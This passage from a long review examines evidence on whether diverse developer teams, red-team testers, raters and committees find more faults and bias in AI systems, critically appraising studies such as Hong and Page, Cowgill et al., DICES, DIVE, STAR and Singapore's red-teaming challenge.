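In the simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and problem solvers search for a high value. Each solver has a rule made of three numbers. A solver with the rule (1, 4, 11) checks the points one, four and eleven steps ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three is higher. In a group, solvers take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until none of them can find a higher value.

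When the rules could use steps of up to 12, the ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.56, while ten chosen at random reached 94.53. With steps of up to 20, the gap widened, with the best solvers averaging 93.52 and the random group 96.08. The best solvers tended to have similar rules and so got stuck at the same points. But the solvers differed little in individual ability. In one typical run, the best scored 87.3 on its own and the worst 84.3. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about choosing between an expert and someone much weaker, such as the trainee recruiter.

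The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best solution, that whenever one solver gets stuck another can improve on the result, and that one solver is better than all the others. Hong and Page argue that under these assumptions, for some group sizes, a randomly drawn group will outperform the best individuals from a larger pool.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. She illustrates the proof with six solvers, picked by rolling a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick each solver at least once, and a group that includes all six always finds the best solution. Ten thousand rolls will almost certainly pick the best solver more than fifty times, so the "fifty best" of those picks are fifty copies of one solver, who sometimes gets stuck. The first group's win is unsurprising,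 and employers do not choose between a varied team and fifty copies of one person. Thompson also found a counterexample to the theorem as published. Adding the assumption that no two solutions have the same value repairs the theorem.

Thompson accepted the simulation's results but not Hong and Page's explanation for them. She repeated the simulation with groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and these groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that randomness, which often improves computer searches, explained the result better than diversity did.

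Several philosophers have replied to Thompson. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls her mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but finds considerable value in her point about randomness. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* rejects that point too and argues that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. The measure looks inadequate because it compares two rules position by position, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different although they check the same distances. A group can get the highest diversity score without searching more widely. This weakens Thompson's test, but it doesn't show that Hong and Page were right.

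Later work suggests the result depends heavily on the problem. Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, found that the best individuals win when neighbouring points have similar values, so that a good solution hints at where better ones are, though a larger pool of rules can favour diversity again. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* repeated Hong and Page's work and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that their models can't reliably show when. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) uses different assumptions to prove an opposite theorem, in which ability wins. An employer would need to know which assumptions fit its team before relying on either theorem.

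Hong and Page are more careful than many people who cite them. Their model concerns differences in how people approach a problem. They think race, gender and age may influence that approach, but warn that groups diverse in these ways often have more conflict, poorer communication and less trust. They also acknowledge that the model leaves out communication.

That omission is serious for AI oversight. Simulated solvers can see which of two points has the higher value, so they never have to persuade each other that a discovery is good. A recruiter who thinks a hiring score is unfair has no such number to show the engineer. Reviewers usually have to decide whether an output is faulty or sound. The philosopher Hein Duijf notes that researchers had not systematically studied the trade-off between diversity and expertise in small groups that discuss such yes-or-no questions. For these decisions,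 the formulas for joint misses are a better guide than Hong and Page's theorem, because an organisation can measure its own reviewers' miss rates.

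## Whether diverse development teams build less biased AI

The usual argument for diverse AI teams is that they build less biased systems. If most of the people who build a hiring system are men with similar backgrounds, they may not notice that it works badly for women, whereas a more diverse team might. This argument combines the claim that some developers write less biased code than others with the claim that developers from different groups make different mistakes, and the two need separate tests. An experiment with about 400 engineers found no sign that women or minority engineers write less biased code, but found that men's errors tend to resemble other men's.

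### An experiment with 400 engineers

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked every engineer to write a program that predicts people's maths scores from the kind of facts found on a job application. The programs learned from an international survey of adult skills, then made a total of about 8.2 million predictions for 20,000 people outside the training data. Roughly 80 per cent of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a university, where the task was graded homework. The rest were freelancers, who averaged 3.9 years of work experience, compared with 1.2 for the bootcamp participants.

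Everyone in the survey had taken a standardised maths test, so the researchers could check the predictions even for people a real employer would have rejected. They also gave the programs pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender, to see whether the predicted score changed.

The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups, three of which got biased training data. The trial's public registry entry, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), calls this data a "dataset of convenience". It contained people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths, so it was biased against women. A company has a similar problem when it trains a model on data about the people it happened to hire and then uses the model to assess everyone who applies.

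| Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | None | Baseline for comparison |
| Representative | None | Less bias, and engineers worked longer |
| Biased | A plain reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate, mainly because predictions were less erratic, with little of the gain coming from lower bias |
| Biased | The reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for unrepresentative samples | Less bias from engineers who understood the paper, but most did not follow it, and the group's programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder |

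The researchers also varied the rewards within each group. For example, some bootcamp participants needed higher accuracy to pass than others, and some could earn more extra credit.

Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of representative data arose because engineers who had it worked longer and responded more to the rewards. Cowgill and colleagues explain that an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good. A manager who sees a model that looks carelessly built may therefore have a data problem as well as a staff problem.

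The engineers' characteristics mattered much less. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased code. They also found none for engineers who showed little bias on an implicit association test, which infers unconscious attitudes from how quickly people link ideas such as gender and careers. In the American survey described earlier, women rated values such as fairness as more important than other respondents did. But caring about fairness may not help much when the problem is in a dataset that looks ordinary.

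### What averaging men's and women's predictions can fix

The engineers' errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly by gender. If one man's program predicted too high a score for an applicant, another man's program was more likely to do the same. Cowgill and colleagues then simulated teams by averaging two engineers' predictions. Mixed-gender pairs were more accurate because the woman's program was as good as the man's but made different errors.

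The arithmetic is similar to that of two reviewers who miss different failures. If two programs have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging them multiplies the typical error by

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

Suppose two programs are each typically wrong by 10 points. Averaging their results reduces the typical error to 8.9 points if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, and to 7.1 points if their errors are uncorrelated.

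Averaging two programs' predictions can't remove a bias that both share. If a man's program and a woman's program each score female applicants five points too low, the average will also be five points too low. Cowgill and colleagues found no difference in bias between men's and women's code, so their result is much stronger evidence that mixed teams improve accuracy than that they prevent discrimination.

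The simulated teams also never had to work together. Averaging gives both members an equal say, but in a real team one engineer may ignore the other or persuade them to make the same mistake. A real team could also ask where the data came from and refuse to use them, which the experiment did not allow. The researchers chose the data for everyone, so the experiment can't show whether a diverse team would have picked a better dataset. That is probably where such a team could do the most good, because the data turned out to matter most.

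The finding about minority engineers is particularly uncertain. Only around 20 of the engineers, or about 5 per cent, were Black or Latino, which is about five in each of the four groups. More than half were East Asian. The study could easily have missed a real difference between Black engineers and others.

The result on correlated errors also needs to be replicated. Cowgill and colleagues call their trial preregistered, but its first registry entry is dated 20 May 2019, 17 days after the trial's listed start. The public part of the entry describes a plan to compare men's code with other engineers' code and does not mention correlated errors, so this finding may have come from exploring the results.

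VentureBeat misreported the experiment in an article whose web address still says that white men are "the worst at reducing AI bias". The paper did not find this, and the site corrected its headline and text. The corrected article accepts that individual engineers were about equally biased, but still concludes that more diverse teams will reduce the chance of "compounding biases". That is a reasonable guess about errors, but Cowgill and colleagues did not observe any real teams.

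### What developers say about their own teams

Developers on diverse teams often say that the diversity helps, as de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) report in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*. They collected accounts from 25 people on four AI projects at one software company that operates in Brazil and Portugal. The projects included a sign-language translator and a facial recognition system for a cosmetics company. Sixteen of the participants were men, and 20 were White.

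The most useful accounts describe actual events. Participants recalled that having a deaf colleague led one team to rethink how people would interact with its system, and one participant said it "completely changed the way we worked". Another described a team that revised a dataset to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches of skin, because standard models had failed to represent them. The revision was a clear improvement, but it is uncertain from the account whether the team's diversity led to it.

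Other accounts are closer to predictions. One participant said that in an all-white team "there might not be someone with the sensitivity to notice" racial bias. This may well be true, but it is an opinion about a hypothetical team.

Accounts like these can show that a colleague's background sometimes reveals a problem, and suggest how. But like the interviews about launch deadlines, they have no comparison group, so they can't show whether the team would have found the problem anyway, for instance by inviting deaf people to try a prototype.

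The participants also reported no conflict or other drawbacks, which is surprising because other research often finds them. De Souza Santos and colleagues suggest that the participants may have given socially acceptable answers because they were not anonymous to the interviewers. Another possible reason they give is that the interviews were about how diversity affects the detection of bias, which almost everyone considers a good thing.

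A related paper, *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, 2026), does not add independent support. It lists six warning signs of bias in AI projects, named after "code smells", the programmers' term for signs in code that something deeper may be wrong. Both papers describe 25 participants on four matching projects, interviewed between 1 June and 5 July 2024, with the same breakdown by gender, job, education and ethnicity. Some quotations are almost identical. The two papers should therefore count as one set of interviews, although the second adds observations of the company's online discussions and an analysis of testing documents.

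Four of the warning signs are technical: an oversimplified picture of where people will use the system, unbalanced data, unsuitable performance measures and unsystematic testing. The other two are a lack of attention to differences between users and a team whose members are too alike. A manager can check the technical signs directly. One participant explained that a model might be 90 per cent accurate overall and still get every case in one category wrong, which a separate score for each category would reveal. A homogeneous team does not point to any particular fault, so it is most useful as a reason to check who is missing from the data.

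These interviews don't necessarily conflict with the Columbia experiment. Being a woman gave an engineer no special knowledge of how the researchers had selected the maths data. A deaf colleague on a sign-language project, by contrast, probably knows the language and its users far better than the rest of the team, and so adds expertise as well as demographic diversity. Employers who recruit for this reason should ask what a candidate knows about the system's users, since sharing a characteristic with them doesn't guarantee that knowledge.

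### How much diversity helps teams in general

There is much more research on whether diverse teams perform better at work of all kinds. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, combined 2,638 correlations from 615 reports, after searching in 13 languages. Before collecting the data, they registered their methods and decided to treat any correlation below 0.1 as too small to matter.

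The paper looked at three types of diversity. Demographic diversity covers traits such as age, gender, ethnicity and nationality. Job-related diversity covers people's functions in the organisation and how long they have worked there. What the paper calls cognitive diversity covers education, personality, intelligence and values. It includes the subject of a person's degree, which could equally count as job-related.

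| Type of diversity | Average correlation with performance (95% confidence interval) | Range that probably contains 80% of true correlations | Average using only objective measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 0.014 (0.001 to 0.026) | −0.18 to 0.21 | 0.025 |
| Cognitive | 0.020 (0.001 to 0.039) | −0.17 to 0.21 | 0.020 |
| Job-related | 0.042 (0.025 to 0.058) | −0.15 to 0.23 | 0.025 |

All three averages are positive but tiny. If diversity and performance both follow bell curves, a team with above-average job-related diversity has about a 51.3 per cent chance of above-average performance, and a team with above-average demographic diversity has about a 50.4 per cent chance. A manager could not notice an advantage this small from experience.

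Job-related diversity looks most useful only when the analysis includes people's ratings of team performance. With objective measures alone, the figures for the three types of diversity are almost the same. Wallrich and colleagues suggest that beliefs about diversity may affect how people see a team more than they affect its results. However, the changes from the main analysis were not statistically significant, so the apparent advantage may still be real.

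Among the individual traits, the researchers found small positive correlations for gender, nationality, degree subject, job function and length of service. They found no significant correlation for age, ethnicity, level of education or values. Ethnicity accounted for only 9 per cent of the demographic results and gender for 38 per cent, so the figures for ethnicity rest on much less evidence.

The average correlation was somewhat stronger in research and development teams, which are probably the closest match to AI developers, than in other teams (0.058 versus 0.020). The difference was clearest for job-related diversity. The link with job-related and cognitive diversity was also stronger for more complex tasks, though the link with demographic diversity was not, and even these averages stayed below 0.1.

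The wide ranges in the table matter as much as the averages, because diversity goes with noticeably better performance in some settings and noticeably worse performance in others. Wallrich and colleagues could explain little of this variation. Some of it may depend on whether team members feel able to disagree, but this could not be tested because few studies reported a team's psychological safety, and those that did always reported it as high. The average for demographic diversity may also be slightly too high, because researchers seem to have published only about a third of the expected significant negative results, though that estimate is uncertain.

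Diverse teams may gain ideas but lose some of the benefit through division. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues combined 406 results from 38,304 teams and found that more demographically diverse teams tend to show more social categorisation, the habit of sorting colleagues into "us" and "them". That habit would make it harder for one member to persuade the rest that a model is unfair.

These reviews give good reason not to promise an employer that a more diverse team will perform much better, but they are weak evidence about bias in AI because they usually measured other kinds of performance. Nearly half of Wallrich and colleagues' results came from management teams, and many of those concerned a company's finances. A team could count as a high performer for finishing a lending model on time and at a profit, even if the model was discriminatory.

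### Official advice and the American dispute

Several official documents encourage diverse teams. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, recommends that a diverse team inform decisions about AI risk. Its examples of diversity include disciplines, experience and expertise as well as demographics. Article 95 of the EU's AI Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct, which can include setting up inclusive and diverse development teams. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, includes "diverse team" in its catalogue of responsible AI practices.

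There is a good argument for including people who know the system's users and the field it will work in, and the interviews contain plausible examples. But there is little evidence that changing only a team's demographic mix makes its AI less biased. In the Columbia experiment, representative training data had a clearer effect than anything about the engineers, so guidance on reducing bias should prioritize representative data.

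In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. A company that cites the framework as its reason for building diverse teams should therefore check which version it relies on.

The Trump administration presented the change as part of keeping ideology out of AI. A different argument for it, based on the research, is that a technical guide should recommend measures known to reduce risk, and nobody has shown that demographic diversity does so. A company might also read the advice as encouragement to choose staff by race or sex, which American employment law generally prohibits. And managers with a mixed team could wrongly believe they have dealt with bias when they have not examined the data.

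There are also reasons to keep the recommendation. The framework is voluntary and sets no quotas. Its definition of diversity also covers professions and expertise, the best-supported part of the recommendation, which would be lost if the whole recommendation were deleted. Proof is lacking partly because research is limited, since the Columbia experiment had few Black or Latino engineers and did not study real teams. Waiting for proof could also prolong harm if the people a system harms are missing from the team that builds it.

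Much of the disagreement depends on whether the advice is meant as a hiring rule or as a reminder to ask whose experience a team lacks. The demographic part has weak support as a hiring rule, but the reminder takes little effort and could lead to a useful conversation with users or a better dataset. NIST could keep that benefit by recommending that teams include or consult people of any background who know how a system will affect the people it is used to judge.

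The EU faces a similar problem of wording, because codes of conduct under Article 95 of its AI Act are supposed to have clear objectives and indicators of progress. The number of women on a team would be easy to collect, but the Columbia evidence suggests it would be almost useless for judging how biased the team's software is. A code of conduct could instead require a company to report how its model's error rates differ between groups of users, and which of those differences the team found before release.

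## Whether diverse testers and raters find more faults

An AI company can also look for faults by recruiting people from outside the team that built the system. People often cite research on these testers as evidence that diverse groups find more faults, but that phrase can cover three claims. The first is that people from different groups disagree about which outputs are harmful, and there is good evidence for this. The second is that they notice different faults, so that each group catches some that the other misses, and there is some evidence for this. The third is that a mixed team finds more faults than a uniform team that costs the same, which nobody appears to have properly tested.

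### How companies combine raters' judgements

In red teaming, people try to make an AI system fail to find its faults before others do. A tester writes prompts meant to provoke a harmful answer, and raters judge whether the answer broke a rule. The tester has to imagine how the system might fail, while the raters have to recognise a failure when they see one.

Most projects use three to five raters for each conversation, as Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) note in *DICES Dataset*. The company then has to combine the raters' answers into one verdict, often by majority vote or by averaging scores.

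A majority vote can erase a harm that only one group recognises. Suppose an AI-generated image contains an insult that members of one ethnic group flag 90 per cent of the time. Everyone else flags it 10 per cent of the time, which is no more often than they flag harmless images. Members of the group also flag 10 per cent of harmless images. If five raters judge independently, the results are:

| Panel | Rule for flagging an image | Chance of catching the insult | Chance of flagging a harmless image |
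|---|---|---|---|
| One member of the group, four others | At least three raters object | 5% | 1% |
| One member of the group, four others | Any rater objects | 93% | 41% |
| Five members of the group | At least three raters object | 99% | 1% |

If the group made up a fifth of the population, the mixed panel would represent it fairly, but under majority voting the panel would still miss the insult 19 times out of 20. Letting any single rater flag an image catches the insult but also flags two in five harmless images. The panel of five group members does best, but someone has to know in advance which group the image might insult, and the same panel could be useless for detecting an insult to a different group.

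### How much groups disagree

Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 Americans of different ages and ethnicities, who each judged the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The researchers removed 19 for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 answered 16 questions about problems such as harmful content, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" meant the rater had judged the conversation unsafe. Judgements varied more with some rater characteristics than with others.

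A large, diverse crowd of raters does not necessarily flag more unsafe conversations than an expert does. The raters' majority verdict differed from an in-house safety expert's label in 34 per cent of conversations. In 30 per cent (about 105 conversations), the expert considered the conversation unsafe and the majority passed it, while the reverse happened in only 4 per cent. Majority voting may have overridden valid objections, or the experts may have applied stricter rules.

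*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar study, DIVE, on AI-generated images. Its 637 raters came from 30 groups, each combining a gender, an age range and an ethnicity. The raters scored 1,000 images and the prompts behind them from 1 to 5, for harm to themselves and for harm that others might perceive.

The average differences were small. When people rated how harmful an image was to themselves, a woman had a 55 per cent chance of giving a higher score than a man, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The figure was 57 per cent for Black raters compared with white raters, and barely above 50 per cent for the youngest compared with the oldest. When people rated how harmful others would find the image, the figures for gender and ethnicity fell to 52 and 53 per cent. Groups therefore seem to agree more about harm to others than about harm to themselves.

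Some combinations of characteristics mattered more than any single characteristic. Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as they agreed with everyone else, but for young raters as a whole the ratio was only 1.04. A company that recruited raters by age alone could easily miss this. Rastogi and colleagues chose images because earlier raters had disagreed about them, so their results probably exaggerate how much people would disagree about ordinary outputs.

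Raters from different demographic groups don't always disagree. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly in the United States and Britain, chose the better of two actions in everyday scenarios. Their tendency to favour actions showing a particular trait was consistent across demographic groups.

Demographics may also be a proxy for raters' individual habits and moral values. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that these predict safety judgements better than demographics do, but are costly to measure. Its analysis found that culture mattered even in DIVE, which was not designed to provoke cultural disagreement. Age, gender and ethnicity are therefore useful for recruiting a range of views cheaply, but a company shouldn't assume that any one recruit holds the typical view of their group.

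### Whether groups notice different faults

Disagreement alone doesn't mean that groups complement each other. If women flag every image that men flag and a few more, adding men to a team of women produces no new flags. The women may be better at spotting faults, or they may just object more readily.

Rastogi and colleagues looked for images that one group would flag and everyone else would pass. They repeatedly drew five ratings from the group and five from the remaining raters, then averaged each set. Women flagged 9 to 14 more images than men in each category of harm, and also flagged most of the images that men did, which fits women having a lower threshold for flagging. Ethnicity made more difference, particularly among the 450 images that concerned bias. The South Asian, Latino and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 of these images, about 6 per cent, that the other raters passed. White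 raters passed 17 that the others flagged.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. Each image had about 32 ratings, so only about six came from any one ethnic group. Drawing five of those six a hundred times mostly selects the same people, so one unusually sensitive rater could affect nearly every draw. Repeating the analysis with randomly formed groups of the same size would show how many such images to expect by chance. But chance alone is a less convincing explanation for the opposite result among white raters.

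The researchers also compared their raters with three checks that are more conventional: two automated classifiers and the majority verdict of five people trained in safety policy. All three checks passed 307 of the 450 bias images, and each missed many that the diverse raters considered harmful. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that current evaluations may miss harms that diverse raters are better at finding.

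The choice of images partly determined the result for the trained raters. The researchers gave priority to images that only two of the five trained raters had called unsafe, and then to those that only one had, so the trained majority had already passed all of these. The researchers also had no demographic information about the trained raters, so they could not separate the effect of training from that of background. The classifiers' misses are harder to dismiss, though counting them as misses assumes that the diverse raters were right.

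*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test because it assigned people to tasks according to their background. Its 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. The researchers told each tester which rule to make the chatbot break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which demographic group to target. They planned for members of the targeted group to carry out half of these attacks and outsiders the other half. They then gave most of the conversations to raters from the targeted group and some to outsiders.

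| | Members of the targeted group | Outsiders | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who said the chatbot broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | Yes |
| Raters who said it broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | No |
| Attacks that broke the intended rule | 26% | 29% | No |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | No |

Across both rules, members flagged 45 per cent of conversations. The paper's text gives 30 per cent for outsiders, but its tables give 38 or 39 per cent, which fits the separate results much better. The 15-point gap based on the figure in the text therefore probably overstates the effect.

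Belonging to the targeted group made raters more likely to flag hate speech, but did not make testers detectably better at getting the chatbot to produce it. A company with few recruits from a group may therefore get more from them as raters than as testers. The raters' explanations suggest that members weren't merely stricter than outsiders, but objected to different things. Members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, and were more likely to accept an answer because it included a disclaimer.

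Still, the study had no independent list of correct answers, so the extra flags could be correct or mistaken. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people whom hate speech targets should have priority in judging it. That is a good argument about whose opinion should count, but it doesn't show that those people judge more accurately.

### Who notices bias without a checklist

Testers usually know which rule they are trying to break, but ordinary users have to notice problems for themselves. Twitter users did this when they suspected that the site's automatic cropping favoured white faces over Black ones. They tried different photographs and posted evidence for and against the idea.

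DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, studied how people make such discoveries. They recruited 23 users with varied backgrounds, watched them search Google Images for harmful results, and asked them to keep a diary for two weeks. The participants submitted 160 reports of possible harms involving characteristics such as race, gender, disability, religion and body type. Their own experience of bias strongly influenced where they looked, and group discussions helped them interpret what they found.

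This explains how a varied group could search more widely than a uniform one. But the participants were not typical users, because they knew the study was about harmful algorithms and earned $5 for each report, up to a limit. The study also had no uniform group for comparison.

*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) points out that expert auditors can test only for the problems they think of, and suggests that non-specialists can add to their work. The researchers built a tool that lets people without technical training examine Perspective API, which scores how toxic a piece of text is. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, its users found the problems that experts already knew about and some that nobody had flagged before.

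People are much worse at noticing bias in training data. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) reports three online experiments with 769 people, who saw images supposedly used to train an AI to recognise emotions. In one version, the happy faces were white and the unhappy faces were Black. Other versions showed only white people. The researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally.

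Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that most participants noticed no bias in the images. They began to notice it when the AI made more mistakes with Black faces. In the third experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and white participants, Black participants were more likely than white participants to identify the problem, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. Personal experience seems to have helped them notice unflattering images of their own group more than it helped them notice unbalanced data in general.

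This weakness matters because training data is the main cause of algorithmic bias, as *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* notes. A company can quickly count how many faces of each race appear under each emotion. This would reveal the imbalance immediately, so the company shouldn't rely on someone of the right background happening to look at the images. Coaching users may also help. In a related study, Penn State researchers found that coaching people while they wrote prompts for an image generator made them more aware of algorithmic bias, though they found it frustrating.

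### Professional expertise and language

A tester's profession could matter more than their demographic group when the task needs specialist knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a red team's composition and instructions can significantly change which risks the team covers. It also warns that finding no faults doesn't show that the risk is low, especially if the team had little access or time.

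Few studies compare experts with generalists directly. Weidinger and colleagues had medical professionals judge medical conversations and fact-checkers judge misinformation, but did not report how generalists would have judged the same material. The safety experts in Aroyo and colleagues' study flagged many more conversations than the crowd did by majority vote, but the difference could partly reflect the use of a majority vote rather than expertise.

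Red teams often lack knowledge of how people use a product. *Organization Matters* (2025), based on interviews with 15 red teamers, reports that few of them drew on user research when deciding what counts as harm. One team had placed ordinary users among its professionals and made it the users' job to be disruptive.

Language is a clearer case, because raters can't judge answers they can't read. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, describes an exercise it ran in its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, and 308 online participants tested four models in English and regional languages. They mostly used everyday requests rather than attempts to trick the models.

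Participants drew up a list of local biases before they began. India's experts added caste, which is not a category in the American bias test that IMDA used as a starting point. South Korea's experts prioritized physical appearance, and Vietnam's pointed out that prejudice in their country is often against young people.

Local knowledge can help testers and raters notice faults. One tester asked a model to write a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. The tester recognised these choices as local stereotypes, which a reader from elsewhere might miss. In Thai, a model accepted a tester's false and insulting definition of an idiom that people often use for someone clever or experienced. A rater would have to know the idiom to see the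 mistake.

During the in-person event, human annotators accepted 49.2 per cent of the answers that testers had flagged in English and 67.2 per cent of those flagged in regional languages. IMDA treats this as a sign that safeguards may be weaker outside English, but cautions that the testers' language skills affected the result. The figures are shares of flagged answers, not of all answers, so they aren't failure rates. Some of the gap may also reflect how strict the annotators were, because staff affiliated with IMDA judged the English answers while an annotator from each country judged the regional ones.

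The exercise is good evidence that people with local knowledge can find faults that matter in their countries. It doesn't show how many of those faults outsiders would have found, because no outsiders attempted the same task. In a 2026 follow-up, participants from 14 countries tested AI apps for leaks of private data and again found inadequate protection across languages (summarised on the page for Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026).

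### When disagreement is noise or a difference of values

A sceptic could accept that groups give different ratings but deny that these differences help to catch faults. Raters get tired, misread instructions and click the wrong button. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate sincere disagreement from such errors. In Weidinger and colleagues' study, some raters disagreed because they interpreted the rules differently, for instance on whether a fictional story containing stereotypes counted as promoting them. Clearer instructions could resolve that kind of disagreement without changing the raters.

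However, disagreement between groups is probably not all noise. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) used the DICES ratings to work out rules that describe how each group's majority votes. Rules unique to one group tended to apply to the conversations on which that group differed from others, which would be unlikely if the differences were random mistakes. The paper does not claim that belonging to a group causes someone to rate a certain way.

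Differences in values are harder to deal with. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental health experts disagreed about the safety of AI answers because they followed different clinical philosophies. One clinician might want a chatbot to ask directly about suicidal thoughts, while another might want it to refer the person to a human immediately. Averaging a high score and a low one gives a middling score that represents neither view. Hiring a third clinician might change the average, but it wouldn't reveal an error the first two missed.

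A company can reduce the confusion by separating questions of fact from questions of value. Raters can cite evidence that a Malay phrase is or isn't a common insult, for example, but the company's threshold for blocking offensive answers is a matter of policy.

*Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a new multilingual safety test, makes a similar distinction. Local raters judge whether an answer is safe under their country's laws and social conditions, and separately whether it is culturally appropriate, so an answer can be rude without counting as unsafe. But the panels are small. In India, the Tamil, Hindi and Indian English panels have only four raters each, so one unusual rater could have a large influence.

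Weidinger and colleagues' method of combining ratings also preserves more information than a vote. Two raters explain their scores, and if the scores are at least two steps apart on a four-point scale, a third rater reads both explanations and gives a judgement. A lone objector can point out something the other rater missed. The third raters usually weighed both arguments rather than picking a side. The researchers didn't test whether this led to more accurate verdicts than voting.

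### What a mixed team finds for the same money

The main studies support different parts of the case for diversity:

| Study | Evidence that groups disagree | Evidence that groups notice different faults |
|---|---|---|
| Aroyo and colleagues | Yes, for some characteristics | Limited, because there was no agreed list of faults |
| Rastogi and colleagues | Yes, but average differences were small | Some, mainly for images about bias |
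| Weidinger and colleagues | Yes, for raters of hate speech | Some for raters, but none for testers |
| DeVos and colleagues | Not measured | Suggestive, because experience guided people's searches |
| Penn State | Yes, in the experiment with equal numbers of Black and white people | Some, mainly when Black faces represented unhappiness |
| IMDA | Not measured | Plausible examples, but no comparison with outsiders |

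None of these studies compared how many confirmed faults mixed and uniform teams found for the same cost. Rastogi and colleagues came closest by using equal numbers of ratings. With five ratings per image from each group, a mixture of non-white raters flagged 17 bias images that white raters passed. But nobody established which of those images were faulty. South Asian, Latino and Black raters also each flagged more images that the mixture of everyone else had missed. For some faults, the right specialists may be better than a mixed panel.

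This work is slow. Weidinger and colleagues' participants spent 3,236 hours on their conversations, or about 23 minutes on each, and roughly half of that time went on rating. Matching people to the targeted groups adds recruitment work, and the researchers couldn't find as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as they wanted.

Better instructions may be a cheaper way to widen the search than recruiting different testers. The testers in this study concentrated on race and gender because the researchers had told them to. In two earlier exercises with open-ended instructions, testers concentrated on other subjects, such as malicious use and personal data. Those exercises used different people and models, so the instructions may not explain the difference. Still, a company should try telling its existing testers where to look before concluding that it needs different ones.

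Another cheap option is to have an AI imitate people with different backgrounds. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small AI model to rate images as a member of each demographic group would. Its scores correlated only weakly with those of real raters (0.23), though current models are far more capable and might do better. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses invented characters to help human testers think of new attacks. Because the characters are removed from the testers' own lives, testers may be able to probe upsetting subjects more aggressively, but the results could also be less like what real users experience.

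A fair trial would randomly assign equally skilled testers to mixed or uniform teams. Each team would have the same instructions and budget, including the cost of recruitment. People who know the affected communities would check each reported fault without knowing which team found it. The researchers would count each confirmed fault once, however many testers reported it, and would also count false alarms.

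## Whether pairs, committees and boards oversee AI better than individuals

Raters and testers usually work alone, and somebody else combines their verdicts. People make many other decisions about AI through discussion, as when two recruiters settle a doubtful score or a committee approves a new tool. Discussion lets people correct one another's mistakes and pool facts that only some of them know, but it also makes their judgements less independent. Once a confident colleague has called an output sound, the others may check it less carefully or keep their doubts to themselves.

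Rank adds to the problem. Senior doctors often question juniors thoroughly to test their recommendations, and Morgan and colleagues note that the way they do this can make juniors reluctant to check the seniors' decisions. Sharing a decision can also weaken each person's sense of responsibility for it. Hospitals in England and Wales partly guard against this by giving every admitted patient a named consultant, though other professionals may remain liable for their own part of the decision.

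### Decisions that depend on facts held by different people

Suppose three managers must decide whether to launch an AI system. All three know the same four good test results, and each also knows of two faults that the others haven't heard about. Each manager sees four reasons to launch and two to wait, so they would vote unanimously to launch, although together they know of six faults. Careful separate reviews followed by a vote can't solve this problem, because the managers have to tell each other what they know.

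Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, and have used such tasks since the 1980s to study why groups choose badly. Group members tend to repeat what everyone already knows, partly because others can confirm it, and they often compare preferences before comparing facts.

In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave 215 students in 81 teams a task of this kind, in which each team had to pick the best of four pilots for an airline. All members saw the same 16 facts, which made the best candidate look worse than the others, and each also had eight facts of their own. Some teams included a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. It had either all 40 facts or only one member's share, and the team did not know which.

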